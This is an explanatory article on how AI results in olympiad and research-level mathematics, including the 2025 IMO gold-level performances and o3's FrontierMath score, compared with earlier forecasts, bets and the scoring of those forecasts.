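# AI results in advanced mathematics that came earlier than experts and developers expected

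## The Olympiad, reasoning models and how a forecast is scored

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries try to solve six hard problems by writing proofs. In July 2025 experimental AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six, which would earn a human contestant a gold medal. Seven months earlier o3-preview, an early version of an OpenAI model, had scored far above its predecessors on two benchmarks meant to be hard for AI: FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Many informed people had thought results like these were years away. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI risk, had bet on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold.

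It matters whether the companies that built these systems expected the results. If they did, they had information that outsiders lacked, and publishing it earlier would have helped. But if the results surprised the companies too, they had nothing to publish, and a government that wants warning of the next jump will find it harder to get.

### How the Olympiad awards gold

The contest runs over two consecutive days. Each day, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, with pens, rulers and compasses but no calculators. Each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. Full marks require a complete proof. A contestant who finds the right answer but can't prove it gets at most one point, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and runs FrontierMath. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?* gives the planned order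 of the problems, from easiest to hardest, as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Each day therefore starts with a fairly accessible problem and ends with a very hard one, and Problems 3 and 6 are usually the hardest.

The International Mathematical Olympiad has no fixed score for a gold medal. The Jury, which consists mainly of the national team leaders, sets the medal cutoffs after the marking. Under the *Regulations*, it may give medals to at most half of the contestants unless two-thirds of its members agree to go higher. Gold, silver and bronze must be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one in twelve contestants wins gold. Myers (2026) explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that since 2015 members have voted using charts of how many medals each option would produce, without seeing the underlying scores.

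Ties can push the number of gold medals far from the ideal of one for every twelve contestants. In 2025 there were 630 contestants, so the ideal was about 52 golds. Only 26 students scored above 35 points, by the count in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), and another 46 scored exactly 35. The Jury's nearest options were 26 golds or 72, and it gave 72.

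Between 2016 and 2025, the gold cutoff at the International Mathematical Olympiad ranged from 24 points (2021) to 35 (2025), according to the table in the Olympiad's *Results*. It has not exceeded 35, the value of five full solutions, since 1995, so for three decades a contestant could skip the hardest problem and still win gold. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) shows three British students who did so, with full marks on the first five problems and zero on the sixth. In 2026 the cutoff fell to 29, and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists a gold medallist who scored zero on Problem 3 and one point on Problem 6.

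An AI system achieves a gold-level result if it scores at or above that year's gold cutoff, though the IMO doesn't award it a medal. Medal cutoffs vary from year to year, which supports Epoch AI's description of medals as "a fickle metric" for AI. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its system scored 28 points that year, one short of gold. That score would have earned gold in 2017 and 2021, but only just reached silver in 2025. Forecasting an AI gold therefore also involves predicting which problems the Jury will pick and how well about six hundred teenagers will do on them.

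### Proofs for people and proofs for software

Olympiad contestants write their proofs in ordinary language, and so did the 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) notes that such proofs typically give the key intermediate conclusions and leave out the minor ones. The reader fills the gaps, and a grader has to decide whether a gap is harmless or hides a mistake.

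A formal proof is computer code. In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, the author states the theorem in exact syntax and justifies every step. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks that each step follows from what came before. If the kernel accepts the proof, nobody needs to read it line by line. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that other software can check an exported proof again.

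Google DeepMind's 2024 result depended largely on proofs of this sort. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that learned by trial and reward on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. For each of the hardest contest problems, it generated millions of variants and kept learning from them. This took days of computation, while the students had four and a half hours per session.

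The kernel's guarantee covers only the statement typed into Lean. People still have to check that it matches the original problem, and they often get this wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their offshoots, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as theorems with a counterexample or with assumptions that contradict each other. Other defects required human judgment to identify. For example, one formal statement kept an inequality from the original problem but dropped the request to determine when equality holds, which made the task easier. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes, since 2 minus 3 equals 0 in its natural numbers.

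Whether a forecast came true can depend on the kind of proof. Resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a forecast or bet, may require a formal proof, accept only a proof in ordinary language, or impose the students' time limit. AlphaProof's 2024 performance would not have met the time limit, whatever its score.

### Computation at the time of answering

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed and penalises those that fail. The text the model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought, and the computation used to answer a question, rather than to train the model, is called test-time compute.

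OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the AIME, a 15-question American school contest with whole-number answers. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, solved 12% of the 2024 questions on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per question. Taking o1's most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The gain from 74% to 93% came from using more computation on each question, without further training of o1 itself.

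Test-time compute upset forecasts in two ways. First, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, recounts that most of the previous decade's progress had come from larger training runs, and forecasters who extended that trend did not account for test-time compute. Second, a model no longer had a single benchmark score, so the best model's score now depends on how much someone is willing to pay per question.

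Proofs looked like a separate obstacle. An AIME answer is either right or wrong, so a computer can check it and assign the reward during training. No comparable check exists for a proof written in ordinary language. Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI listed this among the reasons language models had lagged at proofs.

### What "ahead of expectations" can mean

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of winning Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, and her median year is 2028, meaning she thinks it as likely as not to have happened by then. If AI wins gold in 2025, the result comes three years before her median, but it isn't very surprising, because events with a 30% chance happen often. A result can therefore come years ahead of a forecast even when the forecaster didn't think it very unlikely.

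If a forecaster expected the best model to score 15% on a benchmark and it scored 25%, the result beat her forecast, but the size of her error depends on the range she gave. A range of 5% to 40% includes the result, while a range of 12% to 18% doesn't. Her error also depends on whether she and the developer assumed the same amount of test-time compute.

Even when an event given a low probability happens, the result can mislead, because the forecast's wording may not match its purpose. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6. Language models then solved Problem 3, but it rated only 25 on the American coach Evan Chen's MOHS scale, which runs from 5 (easy) to 50 (extremely hard). Epoch AI concluded in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that doing the obvious thing solves the problem.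 The 5% event therefore happened without the creativity that the forecast was meant to detect.

### Scoring a probability

The logarithmic score measures, in bits, how much an outcome surprised a forecaster, so lower is better. If she gives an event probability *p* and it happens, her score is −log₂ *p*. If it doesn't happen, her score is −log₂(1 − *p*). A forecaster who says 50% always scores one bit.

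Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who put the chance of an AI gold by some date at 10% and 40%.

| Forecaster | Gold happens | No gold |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Ben, 40% | 1.32 bits | 0.74 bits |

If an AI wins gold, Ben scores two bits better than Ana, because he gave that outcome four times her probability and each doubling is worth one bit. If not, Ana scores about 0.6 bits better. Her score is better on average whenever the true chance of gold is below roughly 23%. Epoch AI's 5% forecast received a penalty of 4.3 bits, which would be the same however easy Problem 3 was.

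Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If Ana believes 10%, her expected penalty is 0.47 bits if she says 10% and 0.80 bits if she says 40% to look open-minded. The penalty for being wrong grows without limit as a forecast approaches certainty, so someone who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty.

A gold would not be enough to show that Ana forecast badly. A forecaster is calibrated if about one in ten of all the events to which she gives 10% happens, so a calibrated forecaster must sometimes see a 10% event come true. An observer who initially thought Ana's and Ben's figures equally likely to be right should move to 80–20 in Ben's favour after a gold, and only to 60–40 in Ana's favour after none, which is some evidence but far from proof. Twenty independent events would provide much better evidence. If Ana's 10% is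 right each time, four or fewer of the twenty will happen about 96% of the time, compared with about 5% if the true chance is 40%.

The AI results of 2024 and 2025 are poorly suited to such a count. The scores on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and the Olympiad all came from reasoning models, so a forecaster who didn't foresee those models would miss all three for the same reason, and counting three misses would overstate her error. People also choose to discuss these results because they came early. A fair count has to include milestones that someone expected but that weren't reached.

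### Who could know what

Benchmark creators know their own problems and can test any model available to them, but they usually don't see what developers are still training. They also tend to choose problems that current models fail, so a low starting score is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of how long scores will stay low.

Mathematicians can judge how hard a problem is for people, but their judgments are a less reliable guide to how hard it is for AI models. Problem 1 of the 2025 Olympiad was the easiest of the six for humans, with a MOHS difficulty rating of 5. Epoch AI noted that when the testing project MathArena gave the exam to publicly available models, none solved Problem 1, though one solved Problem 3.

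Public forecasters, including superforecasters (people selected for their record in earlier forecasting tournaments), work from published scores, past trends and what companies choose to announce. They have practice in turning this material into probabilities, but their information is only as recent as the latest release.

The developers have the unpublished results, the training plans and the budget. They also have commercial reasons to promote some results and keep quiet about others, so their statements from before a result deserve more weight than their later recollections. Sheryl Hsu, one of the three people on OpenAI's Olympiad team, recalled the work afterwards for Scientific American. The team began its push only a few months before the contest. Toward the end, it raised test-time compute from minutes to hours and ran the model on an internal set of problems, and her colleague Alex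 Wei graded the output. Hsu said that seeing the progress "made me think gold might be within reach".

By then the model existed and she could see its record on similar problems, so she mainly had to predict how hard the July paper would be and where the cutoff would fall. Someone who put a probability on the same event in 2022 had to guess whether anyone would find a training method that worked for proofs, how soon, and whether a company would pay to run it for hours on a school contest. Outsiders can also use a model's results once its developer publishes them. In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem with a difficulty rating of 30 from the American national olympiad, and Epoch AI used that result in its forecast for July. A hunch from the summer of 2025 should be far more accurate than a probability given in 2022 for the same medal, but it is weak evidence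 that the forecaster could have foreseen the result before the model was trained.

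## The forecasts and bets of 2021–2022 on an Olympiad gold medal

In 2021 and 2022, before reasoning models existed, several people estimated the probability that an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. Most of them had in mind the IMO Grand Challenge, an AI version of the contest that researchers around the Lean proof assistant had proposed, with rules meant to prevent disputes over marking. The AI would receive each problem as a Lean statement and would have to return a Lean proof that the kernel could check in ten minutes. Like the students, it would have four and a half hours for each set of three problems, but with no limit on hardware. It could not query the internet and would earn no partial credit. Its developers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the Olympiad, in a form that others could easily reproduce.

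Some of these conditions made gold harder for an AI than for a student. With a cutoff of 29, as in 2024, a student can win gold with four complete solutions and one point on a fifth problem, while the AI would need five complete solutions. The open-source condition is unrelated to mathematical ability. A company that had paid for a gold-level prover would have little reason to give it away before the contest, so anyone forecasting under the literal rules had to predict corporate strategy as well as AI progress. The organisers called the rules a preliminary proposal, and people who bet on the challenge kept only some of them.

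### How Christiano and Yudkowsky arrived at their numbers

Christiano and Yudkowsky had been arguing about how AI would surpass people. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with large economic effects well before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advances could come abruptly and with little economic warning. They wanted to bet on a near-term event but had trouble finding one to which they gave clearly different odds.

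Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about theorem proving in a public exchange in November 2021. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to see many theorem-proving headlines in 2023 and a win in the Grand Challenge in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a win in 2024 at about 1%, soon raised that to 2%, and gave less than 4% for a win by the end of 2025. Another participant cited a public forecasting website where the probability of a win by 2025 was about 8% and the median year was 2039. Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was at least 16%. He had doubled the website's figure because it struck him as absurdly low, and he said he would have to look into the matter before giving a more exact number. When he noticed the challenge's open-source condition, he set it aside and stood by more than 16% for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025.

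Yudkowsky thought theorem proving had a lot of unused potential because so few people were working on it. The existing algorithms also looked odd to him, as if the field still lacked an idea comparable to the tree search behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He also distrusted confident claims that an advance was many years away. A sceptic who says every year that something won't happen within five years will be right in most years, but may still be saying it shortly before it happens. Yudkowsky guessed that people can reliably rule out an advance only about two years ahead, unless the case is overwhelming. He recalled asking a gathering of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. The only answer was a level of performance on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun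 refers to, and AI reached that level in the third year.

Christiano replied that how far ahead he could rule something out depended on how long and robust a trend he had to work with, and theorem proving had almost no trend. Investment had been so low that a serious effort could increase the computation by several orders of magnitude and find many easy improvements. Even so, he didn't expect such an effort to produce an AI that won gold within four years.

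Christiano had based his first figures on his memory of the 2008 Olympiad, which he attended. He then went through the papers from 2011 to 2020 and found that he had badly underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold. He judged that, for a very impressive automated prover, gold would be unlikely on four of the ten papers, tough but possible on four, and plausible on two. An AI that fell short one year could also try again the next. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and applied the 4% figure instead to a narrower event, an AI solving the single hardest problem on the paper. No new AI result had appeared in the meantime, and his estimate at least doubled because he had spent some time reading old exams.

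### What the two men staked

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a formal prover that had solved many problems from American school contests and two from the Olympiad. In response, Christiano recorded his and Yudkowsky's forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). They were estimating the chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8% and invited Yudkowsky to revise his estimate of "at least 16%". When Yudkowsky did not revise it, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

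Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would score log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit better than Christiano. If none did, Christiano would score log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits better, which he rounded to an eighth of a bit. Christiano would do better on average if the true chance of gold was below about 12%, and Yudkowsky if it was above. Christiano urged Yudkowsky to give a higher probability if he believed one. At 32%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.44 bits instead of 0.13 if none did.

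A single bet on an event that both forecasters consider unlikely is a poor way to choose between them. Christiano had calculated in November that if he said 4% and Yudkowsky said 12%, he would need to win eight such bets in a row to double his credibility relative to Yudkowsky's. In his post, he originally advised readers who trusted the two men equally to trust Yudkowsky twice as much if an AI won gold. One reader objected that this was far too strong, given how little effort either man had put into his forecast, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote. Each man had spent at most a few hours on his number, so the bet tested those quick estimates more than either man's theory of AI progress.

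He also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, might rise from 25% to 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability in a short time, might rise from 30% to 50%. He would also take it as a sign that his error bars were generally too narrow. A silver or bronze, to which he loosely gave 20%, would change none of this. A gold won without solving the hardest problems would shift his beliefs in the same direction, but by less.

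Several readers thought both numbers were too low. One believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, even without inside knowledge of theorem-proving projects. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, but admitted that the point made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion. If practitioners were already above 16%, a gold would show that Yudkowsky had beaten Christiano, but not that he had seen anything his field had missed. Another reader gave 30%, citing only intuition. A third set up a play-money market on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and someone soon bet its probability down from 58% to 40%, calling the bet a steal.

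The most detailed objection came from a former Olympiad silver medallist who had sat on the jury of another elite contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics. Christiano had judged gold only twice as likely as solving the hardest problem, and this reader thought the gap should be much wider. Juries don't mind if a problem can be solved by hours of mechanical calculation, because no student has time for that, but a computer does. The reader argued that existing algebra software could probably solve most geometry problems once someone had translated them into equations, and that a specialised AI might score 35 points on the 2015 paper without being remotely able to attempt Problem 6.

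### The settlement

By early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models had arrived, and traders on Manifold were arguing about what would count. One trader proposed testing a new model on the 2024 Olympiad problems. He reasoned that if it earned gold on questions it had never seen, the capability existed. Another trader pointed out that the bet required the AI to have been built before the contest. Christiano agreed with the second trader and said that only the 2025 Olympiad could now decide the bet.

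Christiano also published terms before that contest. The AI could write formal or ordinary proofs, but it had to submit one final proof per problem, and only complete solutions would count. It had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. The developers had to have written the software, chosen its settings and assembled the computers beforehand, and they couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the one that worked. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If the attempt came within a week of the contest, he would assume that nobody had adjusted the system after seeing the problems.

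The deadline was ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI that existed before the July contest. Christiano wrote on Manifold that he would have raised his probability to about 10% for a version of the bet that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December. That would have reduced Yudkowsky's prize from 1 bit to 0.68 bits.

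The July results made the difference irrelevant. On 19 July 2025 Alex Wei announced that OpenAI's model had solved five problems within the students' time limits, for 35 points. That was exactly the gold cutoff, reached without any partial credit. The market resolved to yes, and Yudkowsky won his bit. A commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that Christiano had confirmed the outcome.

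Christiano had already explained on Manifold why his number was low. He thought that he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the prediction of his that looked most wrong, and that wanting to stay consistent with his first answers had kept the final figure down. But he also judged that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, which is roughly the progress that should accompany an 8% event. We can't determine from one bet whether his range was too narrow or was about right, with the outcome falling near one end of it.

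### Christiano's claim about the hardest problem

Christiano had been more confident about the second event, and nobody bet against him. To avoid arguments after the contest, he set a rule for identifying the hardest problem. It would be Problem 6 unless that problem was geometry, or was algebra when Problem 3 was combinatorics. In both cases it would be Problem 3. He designed the rule to steer away from geometry and algebra because he thought they would be easier for machines than combinatorics, where a solution often depends on an idea specific to the problem.

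In 2024, Problem 6 was a functional equation, which is algebra, and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selects Problem 3. Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems that year but neither of the combinatorics problems, so the claim held. AlphaProof did solve Problem 6, which had a MOHS rating of 40 and which only five students solved. Epoch AI described this as AlphaProof's most notable achievement. If Christiano had picked the hardest problem by the students' results, AlphaProof would have met that part of the test and failed only on time, because it worked for days. One trader on Manifold thought AlphaProof had been lucky that Problem 6 was a functional equation.

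*IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025) lists only one geometry problem, Problem 2. Problem 6 was combinatorics, so neither exception applied and it counted as the hardest. OpenAI's model produced no solution to it, and Google DeepMind's system didn't solve it either. The event to which Christiano had given a 4% probability did not happen, and his penalty was about 0.06 bits.

Even so, Christiano's own estimates imply that 4% was too low. Shortly after he published it, a reader pointed out that the hardest problem could be an inequality in three variables, which standard software might solve in one line. Christiano estimated a 10% chance that such a problem would appear in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give 5%, before counting any other way the event could happen. Still, the distinction he drew was a good one. The former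 medallist had argued that an AI could win gold by solving the easier problems without being able to solve the hard combinatorics, and in July 2025 two AI systems did so. Under the terms Christiano had set in 2022, a gold of this kind called for smaller versions of the updates he had promised.

### Forecasts of scores on the MATH benchmark

Forecasts from this period also covered MATH, a set of 12,500 school-competition problems with short answers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score that any AI would reach on it. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The median forecast from the professional forecasters he recruited was about 13% for June 2022 and just over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasts were so high.

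At the end of June 2022, Google published Minerva, a language model that it had trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva scored 50%. The forecasters had expected the score to rise by about six percentage points in the first year. It rose by more than forty, nearly reaching their median forecast for 2025 three years early.

Wei, a doctoral student of Steinhardt's who later worked on OpenAI's gold-level system, had been even more cautious. When he announced the system's result, he recalled that Steinhardt had asked him in 2021 to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei had predicted 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Minerva passed that score in about a year. There is less reason than usual to doubt a developer's recollection here, because it hardly flatters him. In 2021 Wei evidently foresaw AI's progress no better than outsiders did,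 and perhaps slightly worse.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran a much larger and more formal exercise than Christiano and Yudkowsky's. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the organisers paid participants for persuading others as well as for predicting well, yet few people changed their minds. The central questions concerned catastrophes over the coming century, but participants also forecast dozens of nearer events that would show who forecast well, including when an AI would win Olympiad gold. The median superforecaster said 2035, and the median AI expert said 2030.

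The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that the superforecasters gave a gold medal by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%. These forecasts can be compared with the individual ones using the logarithmic score.

| Forecaster | Date | Chance of gold by 2025 | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
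| Christiano | 2021–22 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021–22 | 16% | 2.6 |
| Reader who gave only intuition | 2022 | 30% | 1.7 |

The forecasts' exact terms differed a little, but the July 2025 results met them all closely enough for a comparison. The superforecasters' penalty is nearly two bits larger than the experts'. Careful study doesn't seem to have helped much on this question. The three worst scores belong to people who went through old papers or took part in a months-long tournament, and the best belongs to someone who wouldn't give a reason. But with only one event to score, the ranking just reflects who gave the highest probability.

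By the time of the 2025 study, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Besides the Olympiad question, three of these concerned AI benchmarks: MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Domain experts had given the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, while superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. With the Olympiad included, the averages were 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters did so by more each time.

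Over all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. This is partly because every group overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it most. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. The AI experts' better results may therefore be partly due to a general optimism that specialists have about their own subject, so a government choosing whom to believe about the next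 field couldn't rely on specialists being more accurate.

The experts also weren't a fair sample of AI researchers. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, as did about a fifth of the superforecasters. The 8.6% forecast is therefore weak evidence of what a typical machine-learning researcher believed in 2022.

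Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend. These results are a good reason to start a forecast from the trend. However, the rules did well mostly on questions where little happened, and a rule that assumes no change will always miss the first gold medal.

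The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run dangers to trust, but they found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Being right about the Olympiad is therefore little reason to trust someone's view on whether AI will cause a disaster.

### Disputes over what counts as a gold

The 8% that Yudkowsky doubled came from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Its question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), opened in March of that year and kept the Grand Challenge's open-source condition. A participant in the November exchange noticed that this made the comparison less clear. If an AI reached gold level, its developer probably wouldn't publish it, so users who thought gold quite likely might still have given the question a low probability. The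 8% is therefore best read as a minimum for the probability they gave to any AI reaching gold level. Yudkowsky's forecast dropped the condition, so he may have disagreed with them by less than a factor of two.

The users' median forecast later moved from 2039 to April 2026, with half of their probability between February 2025 and March 2028. The July 2025 results didn't settle the question, because the OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems weren't open-source. The estimate on Metaculus afterward was August 2026.

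The Grand Challenge also went unclaimed. In a discussion in the Lean community (2025) two days after OpenAI's announcement, Eric Wieser said he didn't think anyone was claiming to have met its conditions. Another participant said the result fell short because it did not use Lean and could not be reproduced. A third suggested relaxing the open-source rule, since the point had been to have proofs that people could verify. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists a market with 929 traders whose outcome depended on the Grand Challenge and on a separate prize, the AI Mathematical Olympiad. After the contest, a share that paid a dollar if no AI won gold in 2025 sold for 99.9 cents, although Christiano had conceded his bet on the same facts.

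A $500 bet made in 2023 avoided most of these problems. A contributor to an online forum bet Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky founded, that an AI would win gold by 2026. They used Metaculus's terms, under which the AI had to take the most recent Olympiad paper, but dropped the open-source condition. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. One commenter still worried that a model might have trained on similar problems, and put the chance of a gold by 2026 at only 30–35% for an AI that had never seen past contest questions. Others replied that the students also practise on old papers. The July 2025 results appear to satisfy the terms easily.

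The bettor's reasoning was also mostly right. He thought that existing models already had good mathematical intuition but lacked a good search method. They wrote out one attempt from beginning to end and, if it failed, discarded it and started again. He expected large gains from making better use of partial work. Reasoning models don't search quite as he described, but they do improve by working longer on a problem, an advance that most other forecasters had left out.

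### Why most of the forecasts were too low

Christiano's explanation was that he had no trend to extend. An AI had never won any Olympiad medal, there were few theorem-proving benchmarks, and hardly anyone was trying to improve on them. That must be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because MATH did have a published score and Steinhardt's forecasters still missed by a wide margin in the first year. They had to guess the rate of improvement, since a single early score doesn't show it.

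Low investment was harder to interpret. Christiano saw that it made the field unpredictable. He thought it fairly likely that a serious effort by OpenAI or DeepMind would earn an honourable mention, with a reasonable chance of bronze, and that the publicity might then attract a larger effort to win gold. This was a shrewd guess about the companies' motives, and Google DeepMind did follow its silver-level result of 2024 with a gold-level one. But Christiano deliberately set aside whatever he knew about the laboratories' plans, and a forecast of this kind depends heavily on who intends to try and what else they are funding. Three people could prepare OpenAI's attempt in a few months because the company had already spent heavily on general language models and on training them to reason. A forecaster who looked only at budgets for theorem proving would have missed most of that spending.

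The expectation that a winning AI would write formal proofs also turned out to be wrong. It was reasonable in 2021, because language models made too many mistakes for anyone to trust their prose, while a computer could check a Lean proof. In a Lean community (2023) discussion, Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, said he had once been 99% sure that the first solutions to the Grand Challenge would be formal. After Minerva, he lowered that to 80%. The mathematician Johan Commelin drew the opposite lesson from ChatGPT, which was so good at producing plausible nonsense that he would believe a computer's proof only after formal verification.

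Christiano had also imagined a formal prover, perhaps a descendant of OpenAI's GPT-f, winning gold in a year with a cutoff of 28 points or less. He expected it to solve the two easiest problems, along with geometry and the more mechanical kinds of algebra and number theory, and thought this would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. The 2024 AI results closely matched what he had described, including the failure to solve the combinatorics problems, and fell one point short of gold. By his reasoning, the 2025 cutoff of 35 made that year one of the least promising for an AI, but AI systems reached gold level with proofs written in ordinary language.

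## o3's FrontierMath score of December 2024

The forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had to look three or four years ahead, whereas the jump in FrontierMath scores came within six weeks. When Epoch AI published the benchmark on 8 November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3-preview had solved 25.2%.

### How Epoch AI built the benchmark

By late 2024 the leading models answered more than 90% of the questions in MATH correctly, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish between them. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced several hundred new problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, including professors, Olympiad problem writers, and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

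Each problem has a definite answer, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula, and a script checks submissions against it. The problems had to be unpublished, so that no model could have learned the answers in training, and "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem, and reviewers who rechecked a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20.

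The problems fell into three tiers. A quarter were in Tier 1, at the level of the Olympiad or an undergraduate course. Half were in Tier 2, comparable to doctoral qualifying exams. The last quarter were in Tier 3, suited to someone starting out in research. These shares appear in *o3*, a forum post about OpenAI's announcement. The post originally described all the problems as really hard, but its author later added a correction.

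For the launch, Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. The models had plenty of time to think, and they could write and run Python code, look at the output and try again. None solved more than 2% of the problems.

### A public problem, worked through

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* gives five examples with solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The second easiest asks how many different sets of four matrices, A₁ to A₄, meet certain conditions. Each matrix is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Applying any matrix twice must change nothing, so Aᵢ² = I, where I is the matrix that leaves everything in place. Three of the six pairs must satisfy a rule equivalent to (AᵢAⱼ)³ = I, and the other three must commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. Two sets count as the same if a change of coordinates turns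 one into the other.

The solution starts with five objects in a row and the four moves that swap two neighbours. Making the same swap twice changes nothing. Two swaps commute if they share no object, and otherwise they obey the rule with the cube. The matrices follow the same rules as the swaps, so each set of four matrices represents the 120 ways of rearranging five objects.

A standard theory then takes over. Any such representation breaks up into basic blocks, and for five objects there are seven kinds of block, with sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The problem therefore reduces to counting the ways to make 1,000 from these sizes, with two kinds each of 1, 4 and 5. That number is the coefficient of *t*¹⁰⁰⁰ in the power series for

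1 / [(1 − *t*)² (1 − *t*⁴)² (1 − *t*⁵)² (1 − *t*⁶)],

and a short program finds it to be 625,243,878,951.

Nobody would guess a twelve-digit number, but almost all the difficulty lies in recognising the five objects behind the matrices. A solver who sees the connection needs only textbook facts and a few lines of code, and doesn't have to justify the answer.

### What people expected beforehand

The best-known prediction about FrontierMath came from the Fields medallist Terence Tao, who thought the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Besiroglu and colleagues explain that the Fields medallists they quoted had reviewed some of the research-level problems. Tao's prediction therefore covered at most Tier 3, a quarter of the benchmark, and an AI could have scored 75% without contradicting it. He thought that in the near term, anyone short of a real expert would need some knowledge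 of the field, perhaps a graduate student's, along with AI and algebra software to solve the problems. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said that the questions he saw were at a different level of difficulty from Olympiad problems and that he had no idea how to solve them.

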